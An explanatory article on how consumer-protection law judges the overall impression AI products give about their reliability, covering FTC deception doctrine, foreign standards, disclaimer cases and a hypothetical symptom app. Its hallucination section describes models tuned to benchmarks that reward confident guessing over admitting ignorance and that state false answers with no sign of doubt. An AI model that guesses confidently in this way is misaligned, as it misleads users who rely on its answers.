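# Regulating the overall impression AI products create about their own reliability

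## How AI products tell people they are reliable, and which laws apply

Consumer-protection law in the United States forbids companies to mislead consumers. Regulators and courts decide whether a company has done so by looking at the *net impression*, which is the message that an advertisement or product presentation as a whole conveys to a reasonable consumer. A company can therefore break the law even if every sentence in its presentation is true. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal agency in this field, has applied the standard for decades to products as different as mouthwash and encyclopedias.

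AI products are a newer and more awkward case. Their makers advertise them as knowledgeable and capable but also warn users that the answers may be wrong. Both messages can be accurate. It is unclear what a reasonable person should conclude from the two together, or whether the net-impression standard is the right way to judge them.

### Why a capable model still gives false answers

The warnings exist because AI models hallucinate. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, such as a wrong date or a reference to a study that does not exist.

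Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to the two stages in which companies train a language model. In the first stage, the model learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If someone's birthday appeared once in the training text, or never, the model has little basis for telling the right date from the 364 wrong ones. They derive a minimum error rate from this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

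In the second stage the company refines the model and measures it on standard tests called benchmarks. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a person's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Companies that tune their models to score well on such tests end up with models that guess.

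Web search reduces chatbot errors but does not eliminate them. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* tells parents that ChatGPT can misunderstand a source, misquote it or mix up details from several. Error rates are nonetheless falling. On OpenAI's internal hallucination test, GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% in 2026, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those percentages apply to the questions in that test, so a user with a different question cannot use them to estimate the chance of an error.

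Reliability also varies from task to task in ways that people wouldn't expect from their experience with other people. A person who can do research mathematics can count the letters in a word. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1. Language models take in text as chunks of several letters, which makes spelling out a word harder for them than it looks. Models have improved a great deal since that 2025 test, but their performance is still uneven. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, 63.4% on a test of professional health questions and 41.4% on a test of office automation. The tests differ in difficulty and grading, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still,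 a user who sees the model solve a hard equation learns very little about how well it will answer a question about a rash.

### Where the claims appear

Most people never read a benchmark table. They form their view of an AI product from other sources, nearly all of which the company controls.

Advertisements usually show the product in use. For the 2025 Super Bowl, Google released 50 videos of small businesses using its Gemini model, one for each state. In the Wisconsin video, a cheese merchant asks Gemini to describe Gouda and gets text stating that Gouda makes up 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption (Ivanova, 2025, *A Super Bowl ad featuring Google's Gemini AI contained a whopper*). An agricultural economist thought Gouda was almost certainly not even the most widely eaten cheese. A Google executive replied that Gemini had found the figure on the web and that users could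 always check the references. Google then edited the figure out of the video.

Viewers of such a video can conclude that Gemini is accurate even if nobody in it says so. Lawyers call this an *implied claim*, one that consumers reasonably infer from a presentation. An *express claim* is one the company states outright, such as "98% accurate".

A product's name can also be a claim. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the FTC's action against a media conglomerate and two smaller firms that sold an advertising service called "Active Listening". The companies settled allegations that they had promised to target advertisements using conversations picked up by smart devices, when the service listened to nothing and they were reselling email lists from data brokers.

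A benchmark score can depend as much on how the test is set up as on the model, though benchmark charts look like the most objective channel. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and explained in a footnote that it had run the test with its own software set-up. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the test's makers, ARC Prize, reports that the same model scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, which is identical for every company's models. Both scores are genuine, but they measure different things, because OpenAI's set-up let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

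At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI showed a chart with bars of the same height for 69.1% and 30.8% (FlowingData, *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction*, 2025). The company apologised, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the error a "mega chart screwup".

Once people start using an AI product, its design replaces marketing as the main influence on how reliable they think it is. When Microsoft's Copilot chatbot draws on the web, it lists links beneath its answer, which can make the answer look carefully sourced. Microsoft (2026) acknowledges in its transparency note for Copilot that an answer may misrepresent the pages it links to. A confident tone can also make an answer seem reliable. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, with no sign of doubt.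 OpenAI makes the same point on its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, under the label "Confidence isn't reliability".

Companies also caution users that their AI products can be unreliable. A *general warning* is a disclaimer about the whole product, such as a line under a chat box telling users that it can make mistakes. Microsoft puts one in Copilot's interface. Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT As Second Opinion, Not Primary Source* covers an interview in which Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said the company has no plans to drop its advice to double-check until ChatGPT is "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains".

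Terms of service warn users more strongly than on-screen notices do. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) requires users to agree not to treat the output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice. In Copilot terms effective October 2025, Microsoft (2025) described the product as "for entertainment purposes only" and told people not to rely on it for important advice. After users spread the phrase on social media, Microsoft called it leftover language from Copilot's early days as a search companion and promised to change it, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*.

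A company may call its product "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" on its launch page and, several clicks away, ask customers to check everything the model produces.

### Who can act on a misleading claim

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the FTC's summary of its powers (2025), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. *Material* means likely to affect a consumer's choice or use of the product.

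The FTC's strongest power is to order a company to stop. If the company breaks the order, a federal court can impose a civil penalty for each violation. For a first offence, unless the company has broken one of the agency's specific rules, the FTC generally can't recover money for customers until it has won an order and then persuaded a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC can also go directly to court for an injunction, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court held that this route does not let the agency recover money. Companies often agree to pay anyway as part of a settlement. In the Active Listening matter, the conglomerate's share was $880,000.

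State attorneys general enforce *state deception statutes*, which prohibit deceptive trade practices. Many of these laws resemble Section 5, but their remedies tend to be stronger. An attorney general can usually ask a court for an injunction, refunds and civil penalties for a first offence.

Private people cannot sue under Section 5. Consumers who want their money back mostly rely on the state statutes, many of which let them recover damages and legal fees, and some of which set a minimum payment per violation. A competitor that loses business because of a false advertisement can sue under the federal Lanham Act. Consumers of AI products face an extra obstacle in the terms of service. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to private arbitration, rule out class actions and cap the company's liability at $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater, as far as the law allows. Users can opt out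 of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. An individual case is rarely worth bringing for someone who paid $20 a month and got a bad answer.

The advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs. Competitors bring most of its cases, though it can open its own. The NAD examines whether an advertiser has evidence for its claims and recommends that the advertiser keep, change or drop them. It cannot impose fines, but if a company refuses to take part or to follow the recommendation, the NAD can refer the matter to the FTC. That threat is a large part of why companies comply.

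### What a complaint, a settlement and a ruling are worth

News reports tend to run these together, and the differences matter a good deal for AI, where there are many accusations and few judgments.

The FTC can issue a complaint as soon as it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, before any judge has heard the company's side. A complaint is good evidence of how the agency reads the law, but its allegations are not evidence of what the company did.

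Most companies then settle by accepting a *consent order*, which binds them to stated conduct, usually without an admission or a court ruling on the law. The FTC publishes the proposed order for comment, typically for thirty days, before deciding whether to make it final. Each breach of a final order can bring the company a penalty, but the order has little force against anyone else. The FTC can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly engage in a practice it has condemned, but only if it condemned the practice in a litigated case, not a settlement.

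The FTC can also set aside a consent order. Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, agreed to an order that barred it from selling a service for generating customer reviews. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, reopened the matter and set the order aside, concluding that its own complaint had never described a violation of Section 5. Rytr is one of five recent AI matters that DiResta reviews, all of which initially ended in settlements.

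A ruling comes after both sides have argued. If a company fights an FTC complaint inside the agency, an administrative law judge makes findings, which the commissioners can review. The company can then appeal a final order to a federal appeals court, whose reading of the law binds the lower courts in its region. But a judge who refuses to dismiss a lawsuit at the start has decided only that the accusations would amount to a violation if they were true.

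### The symptom app

The symptom app, a made-up example, is a health chatbot for phones. Its app store page has the headline "Answers you can trust". Its advertisement shows a woman who types in her symptoms, gets the name of an illness, and hears the same diagnosis from her doctor the next day. The company warns users in small grey type under the text box that the app can make mistakes and that they should check important information. In the terms of service, which users accept with one tap, the company states that it does not guarantee accuracy, that the app gives no medical advice, and that nobody should rely on the app.

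Suppose the woman and her diagnosis are real, and the company knows that its app does well on common illnesses and badly on rare ones. The headline is vague enough for the company to call it *puffery*, exaggerated praise that ordinary consumers do not take as fact. The advertisement shows a real event, and the warning line and the terms are correct.

Suppose a user with a rare illness follows a wrong answer from an AI app and complains. The company points to the line under the text box warning that the app makes mistakes. She replies that she had understood the app to get diagnoses right, apart from an occasional slip, and that the small line did nothing to correct that impression. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) wrote that routine disclaimers "may not cure otherwise deceptive messages or practices". Either side could therefore win, depending on what a reasonable consumer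 would take from the headline, the advertisement and the warning together.

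## Net impression: what it means and whose reading counts

To settle a dispute like the one over the symptom app, a regulator has to know who the reasonable consumer is and how to work out what that person would think.

Section 5 does not define deception. The FTC and the courts worked out the meaning case by case, and in October 1983 the agency summarised the results in a letter to the chairman of the House committee that oversees it. The letter, known as the Policy Statement on Deception, isn't law, but the commissioners attached it to one of their decisions the following year, and federal courts have relied on it since.

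### The three elements of deception

The FTC considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.

"Likely" means that the agency doesn't have to find anyone who was misled. The commissioners look at the whole advertisement or transaction and don't need proof that the company meant to mislead. But if the company intended consumers to read its message a particular way, the commissioners presume that reading is reasonable.

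A reasonable consumer need not be a careful reader. An interpretation can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and the FTC's threshold is that a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers do. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. Companies are not liable for outlandish misreadings. The commissioners' example, taken from a 1963 case, is the few people who might believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

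When a company aims its message at a particular group, the FTC judges the message from the viewpoint of an ordinary member of that group. It gives children, the elderly and the terminally ill as examples, and adds that terminally ill people may be particularly susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure. It also considers the group's expertise, so it would judge a prescription drug advertisement addressed to doctors by what doctors know.

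Materiality covers how consumers use a product as well as whether they choose it. Many AI products are free, but a claim about their accuracy can still be material if it leads people to act on an answer without checking it. One example in the policy statement is a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which could affect only people who already owned the car.

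The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express, if it is implied and the company intended to make it, or if it concerns health, safety or a product's central characteristics, such as whether the product works. A claim that a health chatbot gives correct diagnoses concerns both health and whether the product works, so a company would struggle to argue that it was immaterial.

The commissioners also said that they would think hard before bringing a case about a cheap product that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because a seller who depends on repeat customers has little reason to lie. The symptom app is cheap and its users may open it every week, but they can't easily evaluate it, because someone who gets a wrong diagnosis may not find out for months, and many never will.

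### Express claims, implied claims and silence

The words of an express claim establish its meaning, but FTC commissioners have to infer the meaning of an implied claim from the document as a whole, the placement of its phrases, and the kind of claim and transaction involved. The Listerine mouthwash label, for example, carried the phrase "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a line recommending the product for colds and sore throats. The FTC found that the two phrases side by side conveyed a promise that Listerine would cure or prevent colds, though neither made that promise on its own.

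Layout can mislead people, as words can. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) describes a bookseller's mailing on glossy paper with a ripped left edge, a byline, page numbers and part of an unrelated article on the back. The agency alleged that this format led people to believe they were holding an independent review torn from a magazine, and the bookseller settled. The statement applies similar reasoning to search engines: people expect results to be ranked by relevance, so an unlabelled paid result misleads them about why it is there. A similar argument could apply to a chatbot answer with a row of links beneath it, if the linked pages do not support the text.

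A company can also mislead by leaving something out. A *half-truth* is an accurate statement that creates a false belief because it omits a qualification. A *pure omission* is silence on a subject about which the company has given no impression. Lawyers separate the two because companies have no general duty to tell consumers everything that might interest them. When the FTC rejected a proposal to require nutrition information in advertisements, it explained that the need for disclosure would depend on what the advertisement claimed about nutrition.

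J.B. Williams advertised its tonic Geritol for tiredness, but the tonic helped only the small minority of people whose tiredness came from a lack of iron. The FTC found that this information was material and that the ads were a deceptive half-truth. In a 1984 case about International Harvester tractors, whose hot fuel could spurt out of the tank, the commissioners treated the maker's silence as a pure omission, which made it unfair but not deceptive.

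The line between them is not always sharp, because the FTC holds that anyone who offers a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose. Selling an app that recognised no illnesses, without saying so, would therefore be deceptive. The symptom app does recognise many illnesses, but its company has advertised a correct diagnosis without disclosing how badly the app does on rare conditions, so the case is closer to Geritol than to the tractors.

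The company's most likely defence of its headline is puffery, which the FTC generally doesn't challenge because consumers don't expect a company to have evidence for it. In the 1970s, the company Jay Norris sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" and argued that the phrase was puffery. The commissioners conceded that people commonly use "miracle" for things "short of changing water into wine". But because the same advertising made grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna, they concluded that "miracle" would make consumers more likely to believe the suggestion that this antenna was better than others.

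The slogan "Answers you can trust" might be puffery alone on a poster. It is harder to dismiss as puffery beside a film in which the app's diagnosis matches the doctor's, because the film gives viewers a concrete idea of what they can trust the app to do.

### From the trusting buyer to the reasonable consumer

American courts once protected a more gullible reader than the one in the 1983 statement. In *FTC v. Standard Education Society* (1937), encyclopedia sellers told people they had been chosen to receive a free set of books and would pay only for a loose-leaf service that kept it up to date. The $69.50 they paid was the regular price for both. A federal appeals court had refused to take the deception seriously because it thought nobody would be foolish enough to believe the books were free. The Supreme Court sided with the FTC, and Justice Hugo Black wrote, "Laws are made to protect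 the trusting as well as the suspicious."

In *Charles of the Ritz v. FTC* (1944), the FTC had found that women would take the name and advertising of a cosmetic called Rejuvenescence Cream to mean that it could make their skin young again, which no cream could do. The company replied that no sensible person would believe this. The agency had called no consumers to testify and relied on experts, one of whom thought that an average woman might well take the name literally. The appeals court upheld the order. The judges wrote that the law existed for a public that includes "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous", and they based their decision on the net impression on the general populace.

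In 1983 the FTC, under the Reagan appointee James Miller, wrote that it would judge deception from the perspective of consumers "acting reasonably in the circumstances". It also replaced the older standard of a "tendency or capacity" to deceive with "likely to mislead". The majority presented this as a summary of existing law and cited earlier decisions that had already referred to the "average listener" or to reasonable interpretations.

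Two of the five commissioners, Michael Pertschuk and Patricia Bailey, dissented. They thought the statement changed the law in a way that would make cases harder to prove and could withdraw protection from the gullible people dishonest sellers look for. In 1986, a federal appeals court agreed that the new wording placed a heavier burden on the agency.

In practice the change has been smaller than the dissenters feared. The FTC can still act when an advertisement misleads only a significant minority, and it can judge the advertisement from the viewpoint of a vulnerable group if the company targeted that group. The change leaves people unprotected if they misread a message in an unusual way and belong to no group the company targeted.

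### Kraft and the question of who decides what an advertisement implies

The FTC's five commissioners are mostly lawyers, and they are not much like the consumers whose reactions they have to imagine. The best-known challenge to their ability to interpret advertisements on consumers' behalf is *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, on advertisements for sliced cheese.

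In the early 1980s Kraft Singles were losing customers to cheaper imitation slices. Kraft responded with television and print advertisements saying that imitation slices used hardly any milk but that "Kraft has five ounces per slice". The next line was about a little girl's bones getting the calcium they needed, and the picture showed milk rising to a five-ounce mark on a glass. Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice, but about 30% of the calcium was lost in processing, and most imitation slices had roughly as much calcium as Singles.

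The FTC found that the advertisements falsely implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and more calcium than most imitation slices. The commissioners reached these findings by studying the advertisements themselves, and consulted the survey evidence only afterwards, as a check. In a second set of advertisements, about a school photograph, they found the milk claim but not the imitation-slice claim, although the administrative law judge had found both.

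Kraft argued that the FTC should have to use outside evidence, such as consumer surveys, whenever it alleged an implied claim. What people infer from an advertisement depends on their education, their experience with the product and where they see it, and commissioners can't reproduce all of that in their heads. The commissioners have also read the complaint, so they know which claim they are looking for.

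Kraft then made a free speech argument from this. A company could survey consumers before running a truthful advertisement, find that none of them drew a false conclusion, and still lose because the commissioners drew one. Kraft said companies that could not predict the outcome would stop making factual comparisons, which are the most useful advertisements for consumers, and run vague "feel good" ones instead.

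The judges rejected both arguments. Implied claims, they wrote, range from the obvious to the barely discernible. The FTC may not go "on a fishing expedition" for the barely discernible ones, but it can rely on its own analysis if a claim is reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement. A company can predict that sort of finding, so it has no reason to hold back truthful speech. The judges also relied on a 1985 Supreme Court decision that states need no survey to establish an obvious deception, and on the view that commercial speech is harder to chill than political speech.

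Kraft also argued that the claims were not material. One of its surveys found that only 1.7% of respondents would stop buying Singles if they learned about the lost calcium. The FTC cited a survey in which 71% rated calcium as extremely or very important to their decision to buy. It also noted that Kraft had kept running the advertisements after warnings from a television network, its own advertising agency and a consumer group, and that an executive had defended them by saying that sales were growing for the first time in four years. The judges accepted the FTC's inference that Kraft thought the message increased sales. An AI company would have trouble arguing that users don't care about accuracy if its own documents attributed new subscriptions to a campaign about accuracy.

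Kraft lost, but the Seventh Circuit found the policy argument for making outside evidence "the rule rather than the exception" compelling, and it advised the FTC to settle on a consistent position about survey methods. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993. Stolle (1995), in *The FTC's Reliance on Extrinsic Evidence in Cases of Deceptive Advertising*, proposed that the agency issue an interpretive rule on the subject. According to Andrews and Maronick (1995), the FTC still did not require outside evidence, but the commissioners often gave it substantial weight, and most of it came from copy tests, which are survey experiments on what people take from an advertisement.

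The concern about vague advertising in Kraft also applies to AI. "Answers you can trust" is a feel-good message, and its vagueness makes any false claim in it harder to identify. Under the Kraft approach, the FTC could probably find without a survey that the symptom app's film conveys that the app identifies illnesses correctly. It is less obvious that the film conveys this about rare illnesses, so the agency would be wise to survey consumers on that point.

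### ECM BioFilms and readers who get the science wrong

In *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2017), the Sixth Circuit had to decide what the word "biodegradable" conveyed. ECM sold an additive that it claimed made plastic break down faster, and it gave its customers a "biodegradable" logo to put on bags, bottles and food containers. The FTC found that consumers would take the word to mean that the plastic would break down completely in a landfill within five years. The plastic would not break down that quickly, and one expert estimated that it would take 30 to 100 years.

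ECM replied that it had used "biodegradable" correctly, because scientists apply the word to any material that bacteria or fungi can break down, however long that takes. It also argued that consumers were unreasonable to expect plastic to break down completely within five years, since hardly anything in a landfill does.

Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, collected nearly 29,000 responses online for the FTC. Each person answered one of 60 questions, which let Frederick compare products with and without a "biodegradable" label. The label raised the share of people who thought a plastic bottle would fully decompose within five years from 13% to between 44% and 49%. For a plastic bag, the share rose from 21% to 41%. ECM's expert, David Stewart, telephoned 400 people and asked how long something biodegradable takes to decompose. Of all 400, 23% said five years or less.

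The judges found that either survey was enough. They noted that their court had earlier been unwilling to overturn the FTC where an advertisement misled 10% or 15% of buyers. They also rejected ECM's appeal to science, because the test of deception is the public's impression, not whether that impression is scientifically sound. ECM had told manufacturers that its plastic would break down within nine months to five years, and some of them had repeated the claim to their customers. The judges reasoned that if professional buyers believed the claim, an ordinary shopper could reasonably believe it too.

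Many words that AI companies use have both a technical and an everyday meaning. A company may use "accurate" to refer to a score on a particular set of test questions, while a user takes it to describe the next answer. After ECM, proof that specialists understand the word correctly will not protect a company if a significant minority of its users understand it differently.

ECM offered to add a sentence stating that no scientific test could establish the rate of complete breakdown. The Sixth Circuit agreed with the FTC that this was too vague to correct the false impression because it didn't give consumers the rate or extent of the breakdown they expected. A statement that an app "can make mistakes" is vague in a similar way, though whether a disclaimer works depends on more than its wording.

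### Readers in other countries

Other countries also judge an advertisement by its overall impression, but they imagine a different person forming it.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, treats a presentation as misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and to cause a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made, even if the information in it is factually correct. The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", a description that the EU's Court of Justice developed in cases about product labels. In 2024 the court accepted that constraints such as cognitive biases can still impair this consumer's judgment.

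Under the directive, the average-consumer test is not statistical. Judges may work out the typical reaction for themselves, and misleading a "significant minority" is not enough. If an advertisement misleads 20% of readers, the FTC has a strong case, while an EU court could conclude that the typical reader was not misled. But if a trader could reasonably foresee that a practice would affect only a group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the judge takes the viewpoint of that group's average member.

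The best-known Canadian test assumes a more naive reader. It comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Richard v. Time Inc* (2012). Jean-Marc Richard received a letter headed "Official Sweepstakes Notification". Bold capitals suggested that he had won US$833,337, while smaller type explained that he had won only if he held the winning entry. For anyone in the general draw, the chance of winning was one in 120 million. Richard returned the coupon, subscribing to *Time* magazine in the process, and waited for a cheque that never came.

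The Quebec Court of Appeal thought that a consumer of average intelligence, scepticism and curiosity would not have believed the letter, and it suspected that Richard, an experienced businessman, had understood it. The Supreme Court rejected that approach. It held that under Quebec's Consumer Protection Act, judges should imagine someone "credulous and inexperienced" who takes only ordinary care to notice what is obvious. They should ask what impression this person has after reading the whole advertisement once, without dissecting it like a contract. Richard's business experience did not matter, because judges should ignore the personal attributes of whoever is suing. On that test the letter was misleading, although it may not have contained any false statements.

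The ruling interprets Quebec's statute. Under federal competition law, Canadian courts had mostly used the average person in the intended audience as their standard. In *Richard v Time*, Newman, a lawyer for the federal Competition Bureau, thought the decision might bring back some version of the credulous reader whom federal courts had imagined in the 1970s.

Australian judges imagine an ordinary and reasonable member of the target audience, but they are realistic about how much attention that person pays. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v TPG Internet Pty Ltd* (2013), a High Court of Australia case, an internet provider had advertised unlimited broadband for $29.99 a month. It disclosed much less prominently that customers also had to rent a telephone line from it for another $30 a month, for at least six months, and pay set-up charges, which brought the minimum bill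 to $509.89. The trial judge found that the headline was the *dominant message* and that the small print did not correct it, and fined TPG $2 million. An appeals court cut the fine to $50,000, reasoning that people who buy broadband know that companies often sell it in a bundle.

The High Court restored TPG's $2 million penalty. The judges accepted that consumers might know about bundling, but didn't think this would stop the headline from misleading them. They called an advertisement "an unbidden intrusion on the consciousness of the target audience" and said that people who give it only a perfunctory glance aren't being careless with their own interests. They contrasted this with an earlier case about furniture, where buyers inspected expensive goods in a showroom and could reasonably be expected to read the label. It made no difference that customers would learn the full terms before signing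 up, because TPG had already drawn them into "the marketing web" and away from its competitors. The FTC similarly holds that a deceptive first contact may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

AI companies can be expected to argue that everyone knows by now that chatbots get things wrong. The Australian case bears directly on this argument, because TPG's customers had comparable background knowledge and the court still found the headline misleading.

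### The symptom app before each reader

Suppose viewers take the app's film to mean that the app can identify any illness about as reliably as a doctor. That is false because the app does badly on rare conditions. The table shows how a case against the company would probably go, leaving aside for now how much the small warning line can correct that belief.

| Imagined reader | App sold to the general public | App sold to anxious patients | App sold to doctors |
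|---|---|---|---|
| US reasonable consumer | Probably deceptive, if a survey finds a significant minority with the false belief | Clearly stronger case | Weak case on the headline, better on the omission |
| EU average consumer | Closest call | Probably misleading, if they count as a vulnerable group | Outside the consumer directive if bought for work |
| Quebec's credulous consumer | Misleading | Misleading | Same naive reader, if the statute applies |
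| Australian target audience | Advertisement probably misleading, screen inside the app less so | Stronger case | Depends on what doctors know |

The company would prefer to defend its general campaign in Europe. The test there is a reasonably circumspect person, who has probably heard that chatbots make mistakes and may notice the grey line. Even if a sizeable minority missed it, that would not settle the case. The company would do worst in Quebec, where the imagined reader believes the headline and gives the rest one ordinary reading. In Australia, the answer could differ between the film and the app. The trial judge in the High Court of Australia case had accepted that people read a brochure more closely than a newspaper advertisement, and someone typing symptoms into a box arguably pays closer attention still.

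Now suppose the company advertises in online groups for people whose doctors can't explain their symptoms. These patients are more likely than most to have a rare illness, and they badly want an answer. They will take the film as a promise about cases like theirs, where it is least true. The FTC would judge the film as an ordinary member of this group would see it, and a European judge could do the same if the company should have foreseen the effect on vulnerable people. The standard in Quebec would stay the same, because it already assumes a credulous reader.

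Doctors would read the same film differently. They know that one matching diagnosis proves very little, and they would probably treat the headline as puffery. But they wouldn't know from their medical training how this particular app performs on rare illnesses, and they are likely to want a second opinion mainly on hard cases. The manufacturers who passed along ECM's five-year claim were also professionals. A company that sold the app to American doctors without mentioning a weakness it knew about could still face a half-truth case, even if the doctors dismissed the headline.

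## When a disclaimer corrects a misleading message

If a regulator finds the symptom app's film misleading, the company will reply that the warning inside the app corrects it. American regulators and courts may accept this defense if the disclaimer clarifies an ambiguous or incomplete claim, but not if it contradicts a clear one. Consumers must also notice and understand the disclaimer.

### Clarifying a claim and contradicting it

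The best worked examples are advertisements for long-distance phone calls. Around 2000, American phone companies were advertising calls for a few cents a minute and putting the conditions in small print. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, and the FTC issued the *Joint FCC/FTC Policy Statement* (2000), which gives guidance with twenty sample advertisements.

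One sample ad has the headline "All day. All night. All calls. 10¢ a minute", but the rate covers only state-to-state calls in the evening and at weekends. The agencies thought that even a prominent disclosure of those limits would probably fail, because it would directly contradict the headline. Another sample has "10¢ a minute" in 70-point type, but customers must also pay $3.95 a month. Printing "plus $3.95 monthly fee" in 35-point type immediately below would probably be enough to correct the message, but putting the fee in 12-point type further down the page probably would not.

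A disclaimer can disclose a monthly fee without contradicting a headline price of 10¢ a minute. But if the headline says the price covers all calls and the disclaimer says it covers only some, printing the disclaimer in larger type does little good, because readers still have to guess which statement the company means.

The FTC had made similar distinctions for decades, and the notes to its 1983 policy statement give cases on both sides. Litton, a maker of microwave ovens, advertised a survey of independent service technicians but disclosed in fine print that the survey covered only agencies Litton had authorised. The FTC held that this was inadequate because the headline had misdescribed who took part. It accepted another of Litton's fine-print disclosures, that the technicians serviced "Litton and one other brand", because that limitation mattered little. In a case about a contest with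 a possibly misleading headline, the FTC decided that the text below corrected the headline because nobody could enter without reading the text.

The makers of Listerine conceded in their advertising that the mouthwash would not absolutely prevent colds, then promised fewer colds. The FTC found that the concession did not correct the misleading message. But the agency can also be too strict. The lender Beneficial advertised an "Instant Tax Refund" that was really a loan, and the FTC decided that no added wording could keep the slogan from being misleading. A federal appeals court reversed that part of the decision in 1976.

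### Three disclaimers that failed in court

Brown & Williamson advertised its Barclay cigarettes as "1 mg. tar" and "99% tar free", and the FTC sued (Gesell, 1983, in *FTC v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*). Smokers could compare tar figures across brands because the industry measured tar with a smoking machine, using an FTC method. Barclay's filter let in air through grooves along its sides. The machine left the grooves open, but a smoker's lips tended to close them, so people inhaled more tar than the machine measured. The FTC put the figure comparable with other brands' at 3 to 7 milligrams.

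Brown & Williamson's advertisements qualified its number by attributing it to "a recognized method used by B & W and supported by independent laboratories". Judge Robert Bork (1985), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*, upheld the finding of deception, though he thought the lower court's injunction was too broad. The qualifier was accurate, but it did not help smokers compare packs because it did not disclose that the method had put Barclay on a different scale from its rivals. OpenAI's footnote about running ARC-AGI-3 with its own software is similar, although it did at least disclose that the set-up was OpenAI's.

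American judges quote *Removatron v. FTC* (1989) more often than any other case on disclaimers. Removatron sold salons a machine that removed hair by sending radio-frequency energy down a pair of tweezers, and it advertised that the hair would not grow back. It had no well-controlled study to support this promise. Some of its material qualified the promise, and Removatron argued that this was enough. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument. It held that a disclaimer protects a company only if it is "sufficiently prominent and unambiguous to change the apparent meaning of the claims" and leaves an accurate impression. The court said that anything weaker creates "contradictory double meanings". It also held that each advertisement must be judged on its own, so a company cannot defend a misleading one by pointing to a careful one.

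For a disclaimer to count as correcting a misleading message, the company has to show that people who saw the disclaimer came away with a different and correct belief. Including the correct information somewhere on the page isn't enough.

In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), the disclosure was complete and easy to understand for anyone who found it. The defendants mailed about 4.4 million offers of internet access, each with a cheque, usually for $3.50, attached to a form that looked like an invoice. They explained in small print on the back that cashing the cheque meant agreeing to pay a monthly fee. About 225,000 people and small businesses deposited the cheque, and the defendants then added charges to their phone bills.

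The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the FTC without a trial, holding that a mailing can mislead through its net impression even if it also contains truthful disclosures. Fewer than 1% of the people charged for the internet service tried to use it, and the judges treated this as strong evidence that the rest had not known they were buying it. For AI products, the equivalent evidence might be a log of how often users checked an answer after seeing a warning to do so.

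### "Free" tax returns and the word "simple"

The fullest recent treatment of disclaimers is the FTC's 2024 decision against Intuit, which makes TurboTax tax software. Intuit's television advertisements showed a cattle auction, an exercise class and a spelling bee in which the actors said almost nothing except "free". Only about a third of American taxpayers could use the free version, which Intuit limited to people with "simple tax returns". A small line on the screen mentioned this limit for a few seconds.

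Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wrote for a unanimous FTC in *In the Matter of Intuit Inc* that the advertisements were deceptive. Many of the disclaimers were too small, faint or brief to affect anyone. Intuit's own expert calculated that about 10% of the "free" advertising had no "simple returns" language.

Bedoya also found that the same words in larger type would have failed, because viewers would not have understood them. Intuit did not count a return as simple if the taxpayer had a mortgage deduction, investment income or more than $300 in charitable donations. The definition also changed, so that a return with unemployment income was simple for the 2020 tax year but not for 2021. Nathan Novemsky, a marketing professor at Yale who testified for the FTC's lawyers, surveyed people who did not qualify. Among those who had not used TurboTax in the past three years, 55% thought their return was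 simple, as did 28.6% of those who had paid for TurboTax during that time. Novemsky attributed this to people deciding for themselves what "simple" means and leaning towards the answer that saves them money.

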